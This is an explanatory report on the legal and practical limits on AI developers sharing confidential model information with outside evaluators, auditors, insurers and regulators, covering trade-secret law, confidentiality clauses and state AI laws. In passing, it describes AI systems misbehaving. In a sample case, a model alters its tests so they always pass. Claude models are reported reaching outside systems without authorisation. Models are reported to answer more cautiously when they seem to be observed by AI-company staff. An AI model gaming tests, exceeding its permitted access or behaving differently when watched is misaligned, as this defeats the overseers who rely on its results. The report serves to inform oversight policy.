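# Legal and practical barriers to sharing confidential AI model information with outside overseers

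## What outside overseers need to see, and why developers hold it back

The companies that build the most capable AI models also hold most of the evidence about whether those models are safe. They know how they trained a model, how it behaved in tests before release, what it wrote while working out its answers, and what went wrong when their own staff used it. Outsiders see the finished product and whatever documents the company publishes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that most outside assessments still rely on this public material, which rarely shows the conditions of a test or whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result.

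Publishing everything would be a poor remedy, because some of the details would help a thief or a rival and many mean little to a reader without expert training. Companies in other industries show sensitive material to a few outsiders in confidence and let them report their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues give the examples of financial auditors, potential acquirers, product-testing laboratories and penetration testers (specialists whom a firm pays to try to break into its systems). AI developers do this too, but usually under one-off contracts whose terms the public seldom sees, and they have considerable influence over when an assessment happens, what it covers and what comes out of it. When a developer refuses to share something, outsiders often can't tell whether a legal limit prevents it or the developer just prefers not to.

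### Four kinds of overseer

The word "overseer" covers any outsider who checks a developer's models or practices. Four kinds matter, and they want different things.

Evaluators test models or assess their risks, normally under contract to the developer. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) gives three examples: METR, a nonprofit that tests for dangerous capabilities; Apollo Research, which looks for scheming and deception; and Irregular, which measures how well models can carry out cyberattacks. An evaluator needs access to the model itself, preferably before release, and enough of the surrounding records to tell whether a test result is real. An embedded evaluator also places staff inside the developer's offices or systems, with access close to an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in September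 2026. He offered such evaluators access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026).

Auditors check a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard. If a developer claims that only twenty named employees can copy a model, an auditor will want to see the access logs and interview the people who run the system. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because testing one model cannot show whether the company keeps its promises.

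An insurer that covers a developer pays when the developer's model harms someone, so it needs to know how often things have gone wrong and which safeguards exist, more than how the model works internally. Brundage and colleagues say insurers are among those who need a reliable way to confirm that promised safeguards are in place, and they urge governments to settle insurers' pending requests about excluding AI risks from cover.

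In the United States, the main government body that tests AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to share early versions of their models with the government so that the Center can assess their capabilities and security before public release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

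### What they ask to see

Gomez and colleagues sort a developer's information into four kinds. They had internal audit in mind, the function inside a company that reports to its board, but the categories work equally well for outside overseers.

| Kind | Examples | What it helps an overseer check |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | governance frameworks, safety policies, organisation charts | who has authority to stop a release |
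| Procedural | internal reports, system documentation, designs of controls | how a safeguard should work |
| Operational | staff interviews, incident records, outputs of internal tests | whether it worked in practice |
| Technical | model evaluations, logs, monitoring systems, code, infrastructure | how the model and its systems behave, at first hand |

Gomez and colleagues conclude that technical access allows better assurance but also raises the risk to information security. A developer can share its organisation chart with little worry, but the material that would settle a dispute about safety tends to be in the lower half of the table.

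A model's weights are numerical parameters set during training and stored as very large files. Anyone with a copy of those files and the necessary hardware and software can run the model without the developer's permission and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The training method covers the choice of data, the order of the training stages, and the rules for scoring the model's attempts. A flawed scoring rule can teach a model to score well by cheating. A test may detect the cheating, but overseers need to know the training method to understand why it happens.

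Reasoning transcripts record the intermediate steps a model generates before it answers. Developers often hide them from users or show only a summary. Overseers want the full version because it sometimes reveals what an answer conceals, although newer transcripts may be less revealing. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks and changed only who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person. Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, says this recognition is no longer visible in newer models.

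Incident records are the logs, timelines and internal analyses that staff produce after something goes wrong. Anthropic, for instance, has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. An overseer would want to see the records behind the company's public account of such a case.

Documents alone may not be enough. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can do no more than an auditor with none, and that auditors need access to people above all. Such access is harder for a developer's lawyers to control, because they can't review and redact a conversation in advance as they can a document.

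The more an overseer can see, the more confidence its conclusions deserve. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels based on this link. AAL-1 corresponds to the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI, defined as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. AAL-2, the near-term goal for the leading developers, calls for auditors to see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risk across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues judge AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Only at AAL-4 could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company, so for now readers of a clean audit have to place some trust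 in the company's honesty. The link between access and confidence is hard to dispute, but the scale is a proposal, and several of its authors work for organisations that sell or supply this kind of assessment.

### Access, publication and onward disclosure

Arguments about secrecy tend to conflate three events that carry different risks. Access occurs when a developer gives information to an overseer, and publication occurs when the overseer releases its findings. Onward disclosure occurs when the shared material itself passes from its first recipient to someone else, by choice, through a leak, or because a court or statute compels it.

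A developer can agree to give an evaluator access to confidential information but still object to its publication or worry about its security. An evaluator might read a complete incident report and publish only one sentence about it, or publish nothing and still have the report stolen by a hacker. Brundage and colleagues separate access from publication: boards, executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full audit report, while everyone else would read a summary or a version with the sensitive passages removed.

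The dispute over Amodei's proposal was largely about publication. Evaluators could publish their findings, but Anthropic would keep the right to redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary. It could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo replied that a company which reserves such a right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That may be a fair complaint about what the public would learn, but it doesn't address what the evaluators would see.

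A developer has the least control over onward disclosure, because it depends on the recipient's security and on courts and agencies that neither side controls. Trade-secret law, legal privilege and freedom-of-information law affect access mainly because they make a developer consider where the material might end up.

### What developers have promised and what the law requires

As of December 2026, most of this sharing in the United States is voluntary. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads or representatives of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on frontier models, an internal team that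 checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

The pact had no dates until December, when the six companies (with SpaceX now listed in xAI's place) agreed a timetable with the administration's AI task force. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety-monitoring team and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to hold a meeting of its board committee. The timetable sets no date for the auditors to finish. The order is also odd, because the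 companies are to hire auditors a month before they have to set the standards that the auditors would presumably use to check the controls. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. That scope includes how much an auditor may see.

Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House's framework for vetting frontier models before release was voluntary, and that the administration planned to reveal its details only to a select group of companies. Under that plan, the public would not be able to read what the testers may ask for.

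Illinois is the only one of the three states with frontier AI safety laws to require an outside audit. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in early July 2026, is the first state law to do so (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, a frontier developer that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year must retain an independent third party for an annual compliance audit. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028. Only the state attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. LegiScan's bill summary, *IL SB0315*, also lists requirements on access and on the retention and publication of results, so auditors will have a statutory basis for requesting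 records. Because the audit concerns compliance, though, it may call for procedures and incident files more often than for model weights.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act often causes confusion because legislators removed its audit requirement after the governor had signed it. The version signed in December 2025 required an annual independent audit, with a redacted report for the public. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight*, an alert from the following month, described this duty and warned that pending amendments might remove it. The amending act, whose text the New York State Senate publishes, replaced the original article with a new one whose list of sections includes none on audits. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that the final law omits third-party audits and keeps a 72-hour rule for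 reporting incidents. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A later bill, also on the New York State Senate's site, would add rules for third-party verifiers.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) does not require audits either, although the state's own AI policy working group had recommended third-party audits. As *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law, companies choose their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies have the power to verify the claims. Both the California and New York laws require large developers to state in their transparency reports how far third-party evaluators were involved (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*), but a developer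 could truthfully report that none were.

In 2026 California went on to regulate auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two new laws. Under SB 813, a state agency will convene working groups to write standards for verification organisations. AB 1405 sets up a registry and bars anyone outside it from offering or conducting an AI audit. As the Coalition describes them, the laws determine who may audit but don't require developers to hire an auditor.

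### A sample file

An invented case makes it easier to see what each legal or practical limit does. A developer trains a new model to write software and has not yet released it. During training, the model earns a reward whenever its code passes a set of automatic tests, and it discovers that it can alter the tests so that they always pass. Staff notice the habit after a customer has tried the model in a private trial. The developer's file on the episode, the sample file, holds four items:

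- (a) the unreleased model's weights;
- (b) the training method that made it cheat on tests;
- (c) transcripts of its reasoning, some of which contain the customer's data;
- (d) the internal incident report, which records what happened, who knew and what the company changed.

An evaluator would begin with (a) and (c), to find out whether the model still cheats and whether its reasoning shows it. An auditor checking the developer's claim to have fixed the fault would ask for (d), then (b). The insurer would want (d) before setting a price. A government tester would want to run (a) before release.

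The developer has a different reason to hesitate over each item. Anyone who copies (a) has the product. Although the method in (b) failed, a rival could learn from it and avoid the same mistake. The customer whose data appears in (c) never agreed to let outsiders see it. Anyone suing the company would want to read (d), which may also be embarrassing. Embarrassment is not a legal ground for withholding it, but the developer can easily label it "confidential" anyway.

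Six barriers stand between this file and an overseer:

- trade-secret law, which protects information such as (b) only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret;
- confidentiality agreements, the contracts that limit what a recipient may do with the material and whom it may tell;
- security, since every new copy of the weights, and every new route to them, is something else to steal;
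- antitrust law, when one evaluator learns the secrets of several competing developers;
- litigation and legal privilege, because showing (d) to an overseer or an insurer may end the right to withhold it from an opponent in court;
- freedom-of-information laws, which let the public demand records that a government holds, subject to listed exemptions.

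## Trade secrets: what the law protects and what disclosure does to it

Trade-secret law is the one barrier of the six that a developer can raise against almost any request, because so much of what the developer knows has some commercial value. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because the law gives owners remedies against people who wrongfully take, use or reveal their secrets but leaves owners free to show those secrets to anyone they like.

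### The legal test

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a trade secret's owner sue in federal court. The definition of a trade secret, in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, covers all types of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic and engineering information, written or not. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, divides the test into three elements in its model jury instruction *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*.

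The information must first actually be secret, meaning that people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily work it out by proper means. Congress made those people the test in 2016, replacing an earlier reference to "the public". A training technique that every leading laboratory knows therefore fails the test, even if the public has never heard of it.

The owner must also have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. These measures need not be perfect. The instruction's commentary cites a criminal case in which the court held that prosecutors need not prove that nobody ever disclosed the secret. For an AI developer, reasonable measures would include restricting who can open the files, recording who does, and binding everyone who sees them to confidentiality. Signing a confidentiality agreement with an evaluator therefore helps to preserve the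 secret.

Finally, the information must have actual or potential economic value because it is secret. A list of the data sources that made a model unusually good at chemistry would probably qualify, since a competitor would pay to see it.

Most states have their own trade secret statutes, largely based on a model text called the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. FindLaw's *Federal Protection of Trade Secrets* traces the federal definition to this older state law. The federal statute leaves state remedies in place, so an owner can often use both. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) sets out nearly the same three elements and judges secrecy by what is known to people "within the circles that normally deal with" such information.

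To get a patent, an inventor must publish how the invention works, and in exchange can stop others from using it for a fixed term, even if they thought of it independently. The owner of a trade secret doesn't have to publish anything, but has no such monopoly. Under both American and European law, a rival may discover the same thing independently or take apart a product it lawfully holds to see how it works, although in Europe a contract can forbid taking the product apart.

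Confidential information is a wider category than trade secrets. It includes anything that someone has a duty to keep private, such as an employee's medical record, whether or not a competitor would want it. A "confidential" stamp on a document may show that its owner tried to keep it secret, but it doesn't give the information the economic value that a trade secret must have.

An owner can waive a trade secret, but publishing a security-sensitive fact can be dangerous even with the owner's consent. For example, a rival might gain nothing from knowing a phrase that makes a model stop refusing to help with weapons, but an attacker could use it at once.

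### What disclosure does to a secret

Under the U.S. Supreme Court's leading decision on disclosure, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), an owner who makes a secret public, or reveals it to people with no obligation to protect it, loses the property right. Revealing it to someone who has accepted such an obligation does not forfeit the right. If that recipient later uses or reveals the secret without the owner's consent, the owner can sue for misappropriation under the federal statute and seek an injunction and damages. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, a court can award up to twice those damages in addition. Under federal criminal law, a person who steals a secret for someone else's economic benefit, knowing that this will injure the owner, can also go to prison for up to ten years.

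The owner can also pursue a third party who knew, or had reason to know, that the secret came through a breach of duty. But no court can make public information secret again. The preamble to the European directive calls for fast provisional orders because the holder cannot return to its earlier position after a public disclosure. Under the preamble, courts also should not enforce a ban once the information has become public through no fault of the person the ban would restrain. A developer that shares its method under a signed agreement therefore keeps its full legal rights, but still depends on the recipient to protect the secret.

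### Secrets given to a government

Monsanto had to submit health, safety and environmental data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. It had spent more than $23.6 million developing the data. In 1978 Congress authorised the EPA to disclose much of this data to the public and, on certain terms, to use one company's data when judging another's application. Monsanto sued, arguing that the government was taking its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids.

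The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property for this purpose. Whether disclosure amounted to a taking depended on what the company could reasonably have expected when it handed the data over, and the Court reached different answers for three periods:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then promised | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | nothing specific | no |
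| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | secrecy for data the company marked as trade secrets | possibly, if the company received no adequate compensation |
| After 30 September 1978 | disclosure on the terms of the new statute | no |

For the first period, Monsanto pointed to the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute that binds federal officials, but the Court held that the Act did not guarantee confidentiality. For the last period, it reasoned that a company that knows the conditions and still submits its data in return for permission to sell can hardly complain of a taking. Even for the middle period, the Court held that the trial judge was wrong to forbid disclosure, because Monsanto could claim compensation afterwards.

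When an AI developer gives material to a government, the terms in force that day matter more than how the material is labeled. If the government clearly promised in writing to keep the material secret, it must pay compensation for breaking that promise. The developer has little constitutional protection if there was no promise, or if a statute said the material could be published. This rule applies only to governments; a private evaluator's duties come from its contract and ordinary trade-secret law.

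### Does the law forbid sharing?

The argument that trade-secret law prevents a developer from showing its training method to an overseer has five steps:

1. The method is a trade secret.
2. It stays one only while the developer takes reasonable measures to keep it secret.
3. Showing it to an overseer reveals it to someone outside the company.
4. Revealing it to an outsider ends the protection.
5. The law therefore forbids the developer to show it.

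The first three steps are usually sound. The fourth is wrong whenever the overseer accepts a duty of confidence before receiving the information. The fifth would not follow even if the fourth were true, because losing a legal right is different from breaking a law. Misappropriation requires the absence of consent, so a developer that discloses its own secret, even by publishing it, does not violate any trade-secret statute.

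The EU's trade secrets directive goes further, making it lawful to acquire or disclose a secret wherever EU or national law requires or allows it. Its preamble gives audits required by statute as an example, though the auditor remains bound by any duty of confidentiality that comes with the task. The directive also does not affect any rule that requires a company to disclose secrets to public authorities in the public interest.

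The argument works in one situation, when secrets in a developer's files belong to someone else. Martinez, in a law-review post on California's frontier AI law, points out that developers often license proprietary information from third parties under agreements that restrict disclosure. A developer that passes such material to an evaluator without the owner's consent may itself be committing misappropriation. It can ask for consent or remove the material, but its own willingness to share is not enough.

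Developers' remaining fear is of losing control of the information, and it has some basis. If a small nonprofit evaluator leaked a method worth hundreds of millions of dollars, it could not pay for the loss. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, consider leaks by outside evaluators unlikely and think that developers can reduce the risk with non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms. They base this on practice in other industries, which is reassuring but does not measure how often AI evaluators leak. Still, a developer that refuses access on these grounds is making a judgment about risk, which an overseer can address by offering better safeguards.

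### Broad secrets, useful evidence and know-how

The definition of a trade secret is very broad. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) lists model architecture, training data, system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), research ideas and knowledge of what does not work. Even the fact that a developer is pursuing a certain capability could qualify. Courts usually decide whether something is a trade secret only when someone sues, so a developer can treat doubtful material as secret for years unchallenged.

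The pesticide industry and the EPA had this argument about trade secrets in the 1970s. The EPA maintained that the term meant mainly formulas and manufacturing processes. As the Supreme Court recounted in *Monsanto*, companies sued and won several rulings that it covered any data meeting the legal definition, including health and safety data. Those rulings stopped the agency from disclosing much of the evidence behind its decisions to register pesticides, and Congress had to change the statute.

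AI safety evidence can be treated the same way. Charnock and colleagues note that details of training data and safeguards help evaluators find blind spots and check a company's claims, but could also reveal design choices to competitors. Even without any documents, an evaluator who receives the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word, and not just its answers, can sometimes infer the model's size and architecture. Because safety evidence can also reveal trade secrets, developers have reason to choose recipients carefully, but a promise to share "everything except trade secrets" could exclude most of what an evaluator needs.

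Know-how is harder to control than documents. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry tacit knowledge from one to another. For example, she might study a failed training method at one company and later review a similar plan at its rival. She would be allowed to use her general skill at spotting tests that a model could cheat, but not to tell the rival that its competitor had tried this exact design and abandoned it. Yet she might reveal this just by asking a pointed question or raising an eyebrow.

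Under the Ninth Circuit's instruction, facts that an employee has memorised can be trade secrets, but the abilities she has developed at work are not. The European directive likewise protects workers' use of experience and skills "honestly acquired in the normal course of their employment". The distinction between facts and skills is difficult to apply to an expert whose skill consists largely of having seen many training methods fail.

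Misappropriation is also difficult to prove. xAI sued OpenAI over secrets that former xAI employees had allegedly taken with them, and a federal judge in California dismissed the case for good. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its confidential information. The case concerned employees, not evaluators, but a developer who suspected an evaluator of helping a rival would face much the same problem. The developer also could not easily stop the evaluator's staff from taking jobs with the rival. Under the federal statute, a court order may not prevent someone from taking a job, and any conditions on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "not merely on the information the person knows". Because these remedies are weak, it makes sense for developers to be selective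 about who sees what in the first place.

### Redaction in the state AI laws

The clearest legal privileges for AI trade secrets apply to what developers must publish. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. The law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) lets a developer redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify the redaction as far as it can without revealing what it removed, and must keep the unredacted version for five years.

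None of this restricts what an evaluator may read in confidence. Under the act, giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so the developer does not have to publish a report. This removes one possible deterrent to early access.

Writing in the online journal *Lawfare* two weeks before SB 53 became law, Hattingh criticized bills then pending in California, New York, Michigan and Illinois. He argues that even a valid redaction could hide what the public most needs to know. For example, if competitors could copy a new and efficient safety test once they knew the basic idea, its developer could lawfully redact the whole procedure. He also expects developers to redact material that is only arguably secret, for less legitimate reasons, because nobody checks. The New York, Michigan and Illinois bills let the state attorney general request the unredacted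 document, but California's did not, and SB 53 as enacted has no procedure for challenging a redaction. The attorney general can sue a developer for failing to publish a compliant document, and the unredacted copy the developer retains would be the obvious evidence to request, but a lawsuit is an indirect way to challenge a few redactions.

Hattingh proposes two fixes. The first is a public-interest exception that would stop developers from using trade secrecy to withhold information the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks, though they could still redact on security grounds. The second would require developers to submit their redactions to the attorney general, who could contest them after hearing the company's side. Hattingh considers the exception more important, partly because of *Monsanto*. If states never limit the protection of AI secrets, companies may come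 to expect secrecy, and courts may later treat that expectation as property. He notes that in 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a state law on publishing cigarette ingredients because tobacco companies had such an expectation, even though no one had explicitly promised them secrecy.

The constitutional point is a good reason to write the exception early, but the exception would do little by itself to limit redactions. The developer would first decide whether its own secret was indispensable to the public, and few developers would say it was. Review by someone outside the company would probably change more documents.

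A current case tests how far developers can take the property argument. A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. xAI sued, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and its own datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their summaries, according to LawAI. On 4 March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues (AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* gives the docket). PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that he found the trade-secret claim too abstract. xAI argued its appeal on 18 November, and Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal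 their training data?* (2026) reports that the appeals court had published no decision ten days later. If the ruling stands, a developer who wants constitutional protection will have to identify its secret and explain its value, which is more than SB 53 requires of a developer who redacts.

Developers still have a serious case for redaction. A published document reaches every competitor at once, and publication cannot be undone. A company that must give away its best testing methods has less reason to invest in them. It may also write vaguer documents, which would leave the public no better informed. And the public may not need the details if a competent reviewer has seen them. The trial judge in *Monsanto* took roughly this view, reasoning that the EPA's decision to register a pesticide could give people the assurance they needed without reading the data. The Supreme Court answered that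 Congress, not the courts, should decide how much disclosure is enough, but it did not call the judge's view unreasonable.

A developer that defends its redactions by pointing to expert scrutiny has to let some expert read the unredacted text, which SB 53 doesn't require. An earlier version of the bill would have introduced independent audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped them in response to opposition, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. *Free the Information*, a law article that draws on debates about drugs and vaccines, suggests a compromise in which regulators give selected non-commercial users access to secret material and block commercial uses. For AI, this would let more people than one contracted evaluator read the material without giving it to rivals.

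### Immunity for whistleblowers

An overseer bound to secrecy may discover something illegal. Federal law gives individuals immunity under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosure in a court filing made under seal. An employer must mention this immunity in any agreement about confidential information with an employee, contractor or consultant. If it doesn't, it can't recover the extra damages or legal fees from that person.

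The protection covers "an individual", so an evaluation organisation acting in its own name cannot safely rely on it. It also does not cover telling a journalist or reporting conduct that is dangerous but lawful. SB 53 has narrowed this last gap by making it illegal for a large developer to fail to follow its own published framework or to make a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith.

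SB 53 also forbids developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if no one has broken a law. It protects employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, which on a plain reading excludes an outside evaluator's staff. The European directive is broader. It excuses anyone who reveals misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity in order to protect the general public interest, and does not limit the disclosure to officials.

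### The sample file

The unreleased weights, item (a), are a trade secret under any definition. They are valuable, rivals cannot obtain them by proper means, and developers guard them closely. A developer can let an evaluator or a government tester run the model under a duty of confidence without weakening its trade secret rights, but it would lose those rights if it released the weights for anyone to download.

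Whether the training method, item (b), qualifies as a trade secret is less clear than it looks. Although the method failed, it can meet the legal test because it is valuable to rivals as a warning. But AI researchers already know that models sometimes cheat on automatic tests, so that general fact is not secret. The protected part is the particular arrangement of data, stages and scoring rules. An auditor could publish the finding that the model learned to alter its tests without revealing that arrangement. Of the four items, the method is the one an evaluator is most likely to remember when she works for her next client.

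The reasoning transcripts, item (c), are the exception, because trade-secret law can forbid the developer from disclosing parts of them. The developer may share whatever they reveal about its own methods. But if they contain a customer's trade secrets, such as unpublished source code, the developer cannot waive the customer's protection and must either get permission or remove those passages before an overseer sees them.

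Most of the incident report, item (d), is not a trade secret under American law, because a competitor would gain little from learning, for example, which manager knew about the cheating in March. A developer in Europe might try a broader argument, since the directive's preamble treats information as commercially valuable if its unlawful disclosure would harm the holder's business or financial interests. But the value must still come from secrecy, and the exception for revealing wrongdoing might apply. The developer could properly redact the paragraphs that describe the training method or quote the customer's code. It would need some other reason to redact the timeline, the names and the list of what the company changed.

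## Confidentiality agreements and who decides what is published

A confidentiality agreement can cover whatever the two sides put in it, including information that trade-secret law does not protect, such as the timeline of an incident or a manager's name. Developers often want it to cover everything they have not published. An evaluator that breaks the agreement risks a claim for damages and a court order. It also risks losing its access, which may harm a small nonprofit more than the legal consequences.

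The developer and the evaluator negotiate the terms, and the developer has more leverage because it has the information the evaluator wants. How much of a barrier the terms create therefore depends mostly on what the developer asks for and what the evaluator will accept.

### What an evaluator signs

Seven clauses matter most. The clause on scope of access lists the models, records and staff that the developer will make available. This scope can be broad. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic supplied figures on its training runs and computing power, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff, according to a passage quoted in the commentator Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Scope can also be narrow. An evaluator whose contract promises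 only "access to the model" can run tests for weeks but have no right to see the training logs that would explain the results. Material outside the scope doesn't need to be redacted later because the evaluator never receives it.

A permitted-use clause normally restricts the evaluator to using the information for the assessment itself. The evaluator may not sell what it learns to an investor, and it may use it to improve its tests of other developers' models only if the contract allows this. The clause also affects what the evaluator's staff can say in public. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Researchers refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename even in private conversation, and only those directly involved know whose model it is. Staff may comment on developers only from public information, and except in official communications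 they should avoid sweeping remarks, such as a claim that no laboratory is close to a certain ability. METR treats even confirming that it lacks access to something as a possible slip, because this narrows down what it does have. These precautions are sensible, but they can prevent the people best placed to correct a misleading claim about a model from doing so.

Agreements usually exempt information that is already public or that the evaluator worked out independently. Evaluators need this exemption because they often later study the public version of a model they first tested in private. They should be free to publish a flaw that any user could find.

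A clause on review before publication lets the developer check the draft for factual mistakes and secrets the evaluators have revealed by accident. If the clause has no deadline, the developer can delay publication until the model has been on sale for months and the findings matter less. A safer version gives the developer, say, fourteen days to respond and treats silence as consent. Most arguments are about the redaction clause, which determines what the developer may remove from the draft.

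A ban on working for rivals addresses the fear that evaluators will carry know-how from one developer to another. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) describes talks about preventing evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. The effect of such a ban depends largely on whether it applies to individuals or whole organisations. In autumn 2026 METR had a team at Anthropic and also published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, which a METR employee had carried out with a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR could have done both under a ban on individuals by using different people, but a ban on organisations could force each evaluator to choose a single developer, leaving nobody outside able to compare companies' practices at first hand.

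The duration clause sets how long the duty of secrecy lasts, usually beyond the end of the work. Developers have good reason to want no end date for trade secrets, because a court may take an agreement that expires after two years as a sign that the owner stopped taking reasonable measures to keep the information secret. But an incident timeline becomes less sensitive over time, so a contract could let the evaluator publish it after a year or two. AI methods also become outdated quickly, so an expiry date on some redactions would often do the developer little harm.

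Termination clauses determine who can end the arrangement, how much notice they must give and which rights survive. The evaluator normally has to return or destroy what it received, which limits what a thief could take later. Theft is a real concern, since METR (2026) reported two security near-misses that year. But an evaluator that has destroyed its working papers will find it harder to defend its conclusions. Whether the right to publish survives is more important, because if it doesn't, a developer that dislikes a draft can block the report by ending the contract.

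### Redaction, editorial control and veto

Suppose an evaluator writes this about the developer in the sample file: "The model still alters its tests in 8% of runs, because the new scoring rule rewards it, and the company's fix has failed." A developer with a right to redact can black out the words about the scoring rule. If it has editorial control, it can change "has failed" to "leaves room for improvement". If it has a veto, it can stop the report from being published.

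Readers can see a redaction if the evaluator marks it, but they can't see an edit, and they may never hear of a report that a developer vetoed. Evaluators therefore accept a developer's right to redact more readily than a right to edit or veto, and developers who want to appear open offer to keep only the right to redact.

A broad redaction right can still effectively be a veto. If it covers "any non-public information", the developer in the example could also remove the 8% and the verdict on the fix, because both come from inside the company, leaving little of substance in the report. To prevent this, a contract can list the categories that the developer may redact, exempt the evaluator's conclusions, and let the evaluator tell readers what sort of material is missing. It could also refer disputes to a neutral person, though that person would need to read the secret to judge it.

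A contract that requires the developer's approval before publication gives the developer a veto, even if the word "veto" never appears, because the developer can block the report by not answering. An approval right that covers only individual pieces of evidence is milder, since the evaluator can still publish its conclusions. However, the evaluator must leave out each piece of evidence until the developer approves it, whereas under a redaction right it can publish the evidence unless the developer removes it.

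### The negotiations of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that a letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer, responded with conditions for placing evaluators inside both companies.

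On 13 October Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that the same two companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working on their premises would take proprietary information to rivals, and one proposal was for laboratory employees to observe the evaluators. An observer might deter leaks, but the laboratory would learn which questions the evaluators were asking, and its staff might speak less freely with a colleague in the room. Another person, who knew of earlier dealings with the laboratories, told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the laboratories consider crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions.

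*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the two sources, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not fit all of its work, because evaluators it has worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications. Firms new to the work must submit their reports for Anthropic's approval until they know its models better. OpenAI replied that it did not want to approve whole reports. It normally removes confidential details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

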